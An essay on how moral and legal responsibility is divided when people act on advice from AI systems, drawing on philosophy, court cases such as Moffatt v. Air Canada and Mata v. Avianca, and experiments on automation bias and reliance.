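| Could she have known the advice was bad? | Yes, by looking up the rule | Rarely, since the screen shows only a name, an amount and a score |
| Did she have the time and skill to check? | Yes | She had the skill but not the time |
| Was she free to override it? | Yes | On paper, but more than nine overrides a shift bring a warning |
| Did she choose the tool? | Yes | No, her employer did |
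| Did someone vouch for it? | No, a notice told users to check its answers | Yes, her employer said that the score was reliable |

The adviser can't excuse herself by saying "the chatbot told me", because she could have looked up the tax rule. The company behind the chatbot may deserve criticism for a product that invents rules, but this doesn't make her any less responsible for passing one on to her client.

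The clerk can say, "I had 30 seconds and orders to follow the score." That is close to a full account of what she did, and from it the woman learns to question the employer next, who set the pace, bought the software and punished overrides. So the clerk's appeal to the score is nearly the opposite of agency laundering, in which someone uses a system to deflect questions about their own part.

Her excuse has limits. If the screen shows a suspected overpayment of £0, she can see within 30 seconds that something is wrong. If she learns over several months that claimants keep winning their appeals, she should tell somebody, although the employer remains far more responsible than she is.

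Most people who could decide alone are somewhere between the adviser and the clerk. A doctor may be free to reject an AI's recommendation but have only eight minutes with each patient. She could reasonably check the recommendations that look odd or would do serious harm if wrong, and we should judge her on whether she did.

### Whether the AI can take a share

The usual view is that only people and organisations can share responsibility, because answering for a decision means giving one's reasons to others and recognising that they are entitled to hear them. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an article from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, compares AI systems with a dog that dirties the carpet. The owner may be annoyed, but few people think the dog is guilty, because it can't grasp moral matters. Many recent writers say the same of current and near-future AI systems.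 If they are right, the manager can share responsibility with the software's developer, its seller or her employer, but not with the software.

List gives the most developed argument on the other side. He starts with companies, which most of us already hold responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy "from top to bottom", yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks the company itself should have been held responsible, as well as the people in it.

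List then proposes three conditions for any agent to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have access to the information those judgements need, and have control over its choices. These conditions don't require a brain, so a company can meet them through its procedures, for example with an ethics committee that can stop a project. He sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet them too.

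He accepts that existing systems may fall short, and that wanting someone to blame doesn't make a thing blameworthy. A hurricane can do terrible damage without anyone, or the hurricane itself, being responsible. He thinks an AI system could be responsible only if people could challenge its actions with moral reasons and get justifications back. Chatbots can now produce such justifications on request, which makes his argument harder to dismiss than when he wrote it. But a fluent justification may have little to do with how the system arrived at its advice, in which case it doesn't explain the advice.

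Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI systems differ in ways that make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI. List himself notes that people make up a company but only design and run an AI system. He considers the objection that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its members can, but replies that it doesn't matter how a company comes to have this ability. His reply shows that there may be other ways to gain the ability, but it doesn't show that anyone has found one for software.

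Even if List is right, the manager gains little. If the forecasting software were a responsible agent, it would be like a colleague who gave her bad advice. The director could criticise both of them, and the manager would still have to explain why she submitted 130 when she expected to sell 110.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias worried about cases in which there is nobody to criticise. When a conventional program went wrong, one could in principle find the faulty line and the programmer who wrote it. A system that learns has no such line. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns while in use also keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and it has to try things out to learn, so some errors are part of how it works.

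One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building controlled it. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or anyone in the building, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

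Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts responses to the idea of responsibility gaps by whether they deny that the gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them as a serious problem. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that they exist. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some of them are welcome. If every option in a hard choice wrongs somebody, it may be a relief that no person has to take the blame. That idea is more attractive to a doctor who has to choose between two patients than to the patient who loses and wants to know why.

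Kiener's denial is the most useful here because it concerns answerability. He begins with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Still, it would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and some acknowledgement of what happened. On Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if she helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did everything right.

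By this standard, many people are answerable for an accident with a self-driving car, including the engineers, the testers and the owner. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. We can't question everyone who contributed, and it would be arbitrary to single out a few.

Kiener and Matthias are partly discussing different kinds of responsibility. Someone can owe the executive an explanation for the half hour he spent in the lift even if it would be unjust to punish anyone for it. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harm, it's unclear why we would also need to blame them, unless their answers reveal a fault. People who have lost a relative to a machine may still see a need for blame.

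The disagreement hardly matters for people who could decide alone. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejects what he calls the trivial solution, having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the system exists for places where no expert is available. By his reasoning, there is no responsibility gap when an expert is available, as the manager was.

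The responsibility gap returns when the expert supervises the machine in name only. Matthias also says that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or knows things they don't, and that sometimes supervision is possible but too expensive. The claims clerk is an example of the last case, because her employer could close the gap by hiring more clerks.

### The moral crumple zone

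*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people like the clerk, who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a person who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. But managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage that helped start the accident, and they had kept the reactor running.

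Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

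Elish argues that the rules encourage blaming the pilot. Regulators count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed.

She doesn't claim that the operators or pilots were blameless. The Air France crew had the time and the basic knowledge to recover from the stall, so two of the five conditions count against them. But they were less responsible than the headlines implied, because the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in planes where pilots mainly monitor automated systems, and the cockpit kept giving the crew misleading signals.

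In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the driver might face charges and that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down shortly before the crash. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

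Elish chose these cases, so they show that moral crumple zones occur but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians couldn't have known about the software fault, and months of inquiries had already found it by the time the story became public.

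That may explain why her cases seem to conflict with Liu and Li's experiment, in which readers held a reviewer less responsible when the AI had done most of the work. Those readers knew exactly what the reviewer could and couldn't do. After a real accident, the public first learns who was at the controls, and may not learn until much later how little the controls could do.

The manager at the bench company isn't in a moral crumple zone, because she controlled the forecast. The concept is a defence for people who had formal power to intervene but no real chance to use it, and people who did have a real chance shouldn't invoke it.

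### Credit scores and the duty to oversee

Courts ask narrower questions than philosophers do, such as whether a company owes someone compensation or a lawyer broke a professional rule. The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* concerns the advisor rather than the person who took the advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only general information and said that lenders made the decisions.

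EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that borrowers otherwise couldn't get an explanation, because SCHUFA would say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender usually couldn't explain the score.

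So SCHUFA could not escape its duties by calling its score mere advice, and lenders remained responsible too. However, the ruling concerns the right to an explanation and to challenge a decision. It does not cover who should pay for a wrongly refused loan.

The EU's AI Act covers the conditions under which people use advice from AI systems. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

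These duties closely match the conditions for a good excuse. The claims clerk, who has 30 seconds per case and is penalised for overriding the AI, plainly lacks authority and support, and under Article 26 that would be her employer's failure. Neither article makes "the AI advised it" a defence for an overseer who had everything she needed to check the advice but didn't check it.

The duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but that July the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Bench forecasts are not a high-risk use, so the manager's company will have no such duties towards her on either date.

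### A chatbot's promise and invented cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, a customer who had followed a chatbot's advice. After his grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the site said that he could not apply afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

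The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot but accepted Moffatt's reliance on it. The airline argued that he could have found the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was reliable and another wasn't. He hadn't chosen the tool, and the company that knew the rules had in effect vouched for it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the moral conditions well.

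By contrast, lawyers who file cases invented by a chatbot could have checked in minutes whether the cases existed, and checking is part of their job. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he hadn't realised it could make up cases. The judge wrote that using AI for help was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He held it heavily against the two lawyers that they had stood by the cases after the other side said it couldn't find them.

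Later penalties have been harsher, partly because ignorance has become a weaker excuse. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them either. The judge held all three responsible, and none got a lighter penalty by blaming the others. The judge did not punish their firm, which had warned its lawyers about this use of AI.

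England's High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It also said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such filings, without suggesting that their duty reduced his.

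### Green's criticism of oversight rules

The AI Act relies partly on human overseers, and Ben Green doubts that this kind of rule works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He also found that the policies make governments more comfortable using flawed algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong, so on this view an oversight law can create a moral crumple zone.

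Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a similar problem in hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but there is little independent evidence that the products can predict who will do a job well. The audit makes the tool look respectable without showing that it works, as a human signature can.

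Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's criticism applies to bad oversight. Article 26 requires more than a signature: the overseer must be competent and have the authority to say no. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their providers to manage risks, so the overseer isn't the only safeguard. Without her, nobody would notice the suspected overpayment of £0. It is also uncertain whether oversight rules keep bad systems in use. Narayanan points out that many scholars believe small improvements prevent deeper reform, but that this is hard to test.

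The reply is convincing about what the law requires, but less convincing about what employers will do. An organisation can give its overseers a training course and an override button, and still make them work too fast to use either. The evidence Green demands would expose this. The benefits office could slip 50 claims with known errors into the clerk's 900 and count how many she catches. If she catches three, the office can't call her a safeguard and would have no grounds to blame her for the other 47.

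## From shared responsibility to unchecked advice and errors

A benefits office can plant known errors among its claims and count how many a clerk misses, but it can't tell from the count why she missed them. One common explanation is that sharing a task with an AI makes a person feel less responsible for the result, so she checks less. On this account, she then follows more wrong advice and makes more errors than she would have made alone.

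Each of these steps is plausible, but the overall effect can be weak even if every step is real. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 at each step from the AI's involvement to felt responsibility, checking, following wrong advice and finally errors, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between the AI's involvement and errors is 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, which few experiments could detect.

The same errors can arise without any change in responsibility. The forecasting manager may stop reading her order book because she thinks the software forecasts better than she does, even if she feels fully responsible for the figure. A study that finds less checking and more errors therefore hasn't shown that shared responsibility caused them.

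### Feeling less in control

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested whether an artificial partner changes how much control people feel. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with Bobby, a smiling face that the researchers introduced as an artificial partner who could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stepped in on at most 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size. A second experiment added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not act.

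After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. They also held down a key to show how long they thought had passed between a tone, which sounded when the circle stopped, and a change in the circle's colour. People who cause something tend to perceive their action and its result as closer together in time, an effect called temporal binding. Many psychologists use it as an implicit measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the cause of an event. A lower ratio of estimated to actual time means stronger binding.

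| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, first experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Control, second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Estimated time ÷ actual time, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Estimated time ÷ actual time, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Le and colleagues analyzed only trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves. In those trials, participants felt less control when Bobby could have acted than when they were alone, even though their key press worked exactly the same way. The drop was about 5 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. There was no clear drop when Bobby could only watch.

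However, the participants rated control, not responsibility. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes them as feeling less responsible, but a person can have less control without being less responsible. Kiener's lorry driver, for example, had no control over the child's death but still owed the parents an explanation. Participants may also have been right about the game, since a partner who might act first does leave a player with slightly less control.

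The effect also doesn't seem specific to AI. Le told Dolan that her team had not tested human partners. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, found that people reported less control with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. An earlier experiment by Ciardo and colleagues, which Le's team set out to extend, found a drop when people worked with a robot but not with a mechanical pump. So a machine may need to seem like something that acts to have this effect, but it doesn't need to seem intelligent.

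Bobby is also a poor match for an AI advisor because he could stop the circle himself, while the manager's software can't submit a forecast if it only recommends one. The closest case in her office is the option that sends a forecast of 140 to the workshop on Friday night unless she changes the figure. If she knows a forecast will go out whatever she does, she may well feel less control over it.

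Binding, the implicit measure, was by contrast stronger when Bobby could act, which would mean that people had a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues suggest that participants had more choice because they could have left the circle to Bobby, and that having a choice strengthens binding. They also suggest that people track their own actions more closely when someone else might act.

These results do not establish that people secretly felt more responsible. The evidence for the difference in the first experiment was inconclusive by the convention the researchers used. In the second, binding was not clearly stronger when Bobby was active than when Bobby watched. Psychologists also disagree about what binding measures, since some have found it for events that people did not intend. A 2026 paper, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, reports that binding reflected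 the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person was paired with a computer. If so, binding is least informative when people work with machines, which is the situation at issue here.

The participants also acted less often with Bobby. They stopped the circle in about 82% of trials alone and in 68% with him (66% in the second experiment). We can't tell from these figures whether they held back, as in the bystander effect, because Bobby stopped some circles before they could. If they had behaved exactly as they did alone, and Bobby had always acted first in his 30% of trials, they would have stopped the circle in about 58%.

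### From feeling to checking

Feeling less in control does not necessarily change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of what influences drivers to take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware of the road. But their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over in an emergency. The article still warns that many users may feel encouraged to shun their responsibility to intervene. The trust result supports the simpler explanation that people stop watching because they think the car can drive.

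A better test would measure responsibility and errors in the same people. One of the five experiments in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, did this. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges could not.

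Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct reading was on their screen. They did so even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced events about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

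After the flights, the students rated how much they agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more had made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66).

These correlations are strong, but they don't prove that offloading responsibility causes errors. They come from 39 people, so the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.66. The students also answered after making their errors, and someone who had pressed whichever button the aid indicated could reasonably say afterwards that it had taken over the job. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (r = 0.44 and 0.59), so the correlations can't separate offloading responsibility from thinking the aid was good.

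The second correlation, 0.66, is suspiciously large. If offloading led to commission errors only by reducing checking, the correlations between offloading and checking and between checking and errors would each have to be about 0.8 in magnitude. Correlations that strong are rare in psychology. It's more likely that the questionnaire partly recorded what the students had just done.

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to monitor the instruments. The pairs missed about as much as the students who flew alone. The benefit of a second person watching may have been cancelled out by each member leaving the watching to the other, or each student may have relied so much on the aid that a partner made no difference.

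Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had participants search circuit boards for defects after a robot had inspected them. The participants found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did. The manager makes the same kind of error if she skips the order book because she thinks the software has already checked it.

### Making people responsible

If feeling less responsible causes errors, people who feel more responsible should make fewer. Researchers have tried to make people feel more responsible by telling them that they are responsible for a decision or will have to justify it.

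In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) did this with AI-based hiring. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as HR professionals and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had not recognised. Participants could see these mistakes only by opening an applicant's individual pages.

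One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that such systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
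|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| "I checked because I felt responsible" (1–5, paraphrased) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The instruction about responsibility raised responsibility ratings but had no detectable effect on checking or on correct choices. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures but didn't improve choices either. Even so, people who read the warning rated their own decisions as better.

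The responsibility rating has a flaw. Kupfer and colleagues asked people whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law, rather than simply whether they felt responsible. The third group agreed more with this statement, but the software's record of their clicks shows no clear increase in checking. They may have felt more responsible, or they may have repeated the reason given in the instructions. An organisation that asks its staff whether they take their oversight duties seriously could easily get the same answer.

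People who checked more chose better. Time spent on the applicants' own pages, and the number of clicks and pages there, had correlations of between 0.28 and 0.49 with correct choices. This supports the idea that less checking leads to more errors, but another explanation may be that careful people both open more pages and read them better. When the warning made people open more pages, they didn't choose better. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, because every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

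With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of responsibility. Participants in all three groups may have felt responsible already because, as Kupfer and colleagues point out, people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them. The clerk who processes 900 claims a shift may not expect this, so an instruction might change her behavior more than it changed theirs, if she had time to act on it.

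### Accountability for what?

Other experiments on accountability also give mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which students made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, report that accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots' performance in a simulator. They then looked separately at the pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also focuses on people who felt accountable. Comparisons based on how accountable people felt are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check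 her instruments without one causing the other.

A researcher's instruction may have had less effect on professional pilots than on students taking part for course credit, because the pilots' training and licences already make them answer for their flying.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* gave 52 students an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time in identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors than those with the better one, but only when they were not held accountable. Accountable students may have rejected more of the bad advice, but the same pattern would appear if accountability made them too suspicious of the better aid. The groups were also small, with only 13 students in each of the four if they were split evenly.

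Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, citing earlier research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they decided, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. The manager is accountable for the outcome if she loses part of her bonus whenever her forecast is far off, and for the process if she has to show the director what she checked before she moved from 100 to 130.

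This explanation doesn't fit the evidence very well. Kupfer and colleagues told participants they would have to answer questions about their reasoning, which sounds like process accountability, and it didn't help. Being accountable for performance and accuracy, which sounds more like outcome accountability, did help in the flight simulation. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of accountability while people worked with an AI.

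The ease of checking may matter more. In the flight simulations, students could tell whether the aid was right by glancing at a gauge, so those who wanted to be accurate knew what to do. In the hiring task, nothing showed which of the ten applicants had a wrong rating, so someone could feel fully responsible for the decision and still not know where to look.

Teaching students about errors seems to have helped more than reminding them of their duty to verify. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka also varied the training. Students who learned that they could verify the aid's instructions made 3.84 commission errors out of six on average, and students who learned that they must verify them made 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Showing the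 word "Verify" beside every instruction had no effect. None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because it is harder to remember to check when nothing on the screen prompts it.

Accountability could even increase reliance on software when people use it to avoid blame, as it may have done for the bail judges facing competitive elections. If the manager's director questions her only when she departs from the software's advice, more accountability gives her a stronger reason to follow it. Process accountability would avoid this problem if managers had to justify agreeing with the software as fully as disagreeing with it. But if a company counts consulting the software as a good process, its managers can still use the software to avoid blame.

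### When more reliance means more errors

Suppose that people do feel less responsible and check less. They will follow more advice, but some of the additional advice they follow will be right. Whether they make more errors depends on how often the AI is wrong when they would have been right, compared with the reverse:

change in errors = (cases where only the AI is wrong × share followed) − (cases where only the person is wrong × share followed)

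The comparison is with what people would have decided alone. It excludes cases in which the person and the AI agree, because following the advice then changes nothing.

Suppose a company's managers make 1,000 decisions about whether to build an extra batch, and disagree with their AI about 200 of them. At first the managers check the advice, and follow 30% of the wrong advice and 50% of the right advice. After they stop checking, they follow 60% of the wrong advice and 70% of the right advice, so they have become worse at telling the two apart.

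| Only the AI is wrong | Only the managers are wrong | Change in errors when they check | Change in errors when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 24 − 60 = −36 | 48 − 84 = −36 |
| 120 | 80 | 36 − 40 = −4 | 72 − 56 = +16 |

In the first row, the managers make 36 fewer errors than they would without the AI, whether they check or not. Once they stop checking, they accept 24 more pieces of wrong advice, but also 24 more pieces of right advice. In the second row, the AI is wrong more often than the managers when they disagree. Managers who check still gain slightly from it, while those who don't check do worse than they would alone.

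In general, offloading adds errors when

(cases where only the AI is wrong) / (cases where only the person is wrong) > (rise in the share of right advice followed) / (rise in the share of wrong advice followed)

Here the right-hand side is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The first row equals that limit, since 80/120 is also about 0.67, and the second row is far above it at 1.5.

Because the errors themselves change, their type matters as well as their number. If a missed problem does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, 24 more missed problems outweigh 24 fewer false alarms. The formula also assumes that people's own judgement stays the same. A manager who no longer forms her own view may lose the skill to do so, which would make the AI look better by comparison even though it hasn't improved.

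The students in Skitka's study show that people can rely too much on an aid and still benefit from it. Her averages imply these results for the 100 events.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

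The students with the aid lost about 6 correct responses on the 12 events where it failed and gained about 11 on the other 88. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on 20% of events instead of 12%, the net benefit would have disappeared. The comparison slightly overstates how well both groups did on the unannounced events, because any response counted as noticing, even if it was the wrong button.

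### Dermatologists and a fallible AI

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) reports the counts needed to apply the formula to real professionals. In the study, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each one on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the AI wrong on five of the 24 images and told the doctors that it was 80% accurate.

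That produced 5,352 decisions. In 1,384 of them, only the doctor was wrong at first, and the doctors corrected 139 of these errors, or 10%. In 569, only the AI was wrong, and the doctors gave up the right answer in 82, or 14%. Following the AI therefore removed 57 more errors than it added. A few doctors also changed their answers against the advice, which brings the overall reduction to 54 errors, or 1% of all decisions.

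The doctors' main problem was ignoring good advice, which is the opposite of what the offloading account predicts. If they had always followed the AI, they would have made about 760 fewer errors. But that figure overstates what they lost, because Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, and the AI's ratings were always well away from the middle. A doctor who isn't sure whether a lesion is malignant will often remove it or send a sample to a laboratory, which few patients would call an error.

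Doctors who trusted the AI more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at resisting its wrong advice. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the differences between doctors on these two measures, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%.

Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with doctors following about 5 percentage points more of the AI's correct advice and 7 points more of its wrong advice. Applied to the counts above, these increases would remove about 69 errors and add 40. So even an indiscriminate increase in trust would have helped these doctors a little, because the AI was right in most of their disagreements. The same increase would have done harm if the AI had been wrong in more than about 42% of the disagreements.

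Küper and colleagues didn't ask the doctors how responsible they felt, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody could blame them for their answers. The results show how trust affects reliance, but not whether people rely on an AI to share responsibility. In a clinic, the same doctor might follow the AI more often so that she can cite its advice if a patient dies of melanoma, or less often because she would have to face the patient's family.

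### Asking for advice

People who seek out advice may be more inclined to follow it than people who see it automatically. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using a task like a passport check. In their first experiment, 80 people decided whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI also judged each pair, and 92.5% of its verdicts were correct. For half of the pairs, the verdict appeared with the photographs. For the other half, participants saw it only if they pressed a key.

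People asked for the advice on just 27% of those pairs. When they did, they agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically. Correct advice accounted for most of this difference in Kokje and colleagues' analysis, although they describe it as a tendency to follow requested advice whether it is right or wrong. Wrong advice did about as much harm whether or not people had asked for it.

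Overall accuracy was about the same under both arrangements. When people didn't ask the AI, they avoided some of its mistakes but made more of their own on pairs it had judged correctly.

People probably asked the AI when they were unsure, and an unsure person has good reason to follow an advisor that is usually right. Participants also had a reason to be accurate, because the best 10% earned a bonus. Most of them didn't ask the AI about most pairs, which suggests that they had no great wish to share the decision. The requests could also be seen as a way of handing over responsibility, but the experiment didn't measure that.

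Asking for more information can even be a sign of doubt. In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on about 13% of pairs and agreed with the AI less often on those pairs, which made them less accurate when the AI was right. A company that logs its staff's requests for explanations shouldn't assume that more requests mean better decisions.

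In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people decide first and showed them the AI's decision only if it differed from their own. Converting the experiment's percentages to a rate per 1,000 decisions lets us compare them with the dermatologists' results.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Dermatologists | Face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was wrong | 106 | 56 |
| Share of that advice followed | 14% | 16% |
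| Only the person was wrong | 259 | 98 |
| Share of that advice followed | 10% | 59% |
| Change in errors | −11 | −49 |

Both groups resisted wrong advice about equally well, but the face matchers accepted far more of the correct advice and so gained more from the AI. The tasks differ too much to say why. The dermatologists were experts judging in their own field, and the more experienced ones trusted and followed the AI less. The face matchers had no professional judgement to defend, and they saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted theirs.

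Deciding first also reduced over-reliance. People accepted wrong advice in 2.1% of all decisions when the AI's verdict appeared together with the photographs, and in 0.9% when they had to commit to their own answer first. The manager who writes down 100 before she opens the software may get the same protection, and she also leaves a record that her director can ask about.

But total accuracy hardly changed, at about 92.3% with the verdict shown at once and 93.2% with the verdict shown only after a disagreement. In another 1.9% of decisions, the person and the AI made the same mistake. In those cases, the participant saw no verdict and moved on to the next pair without a prompt to look again.
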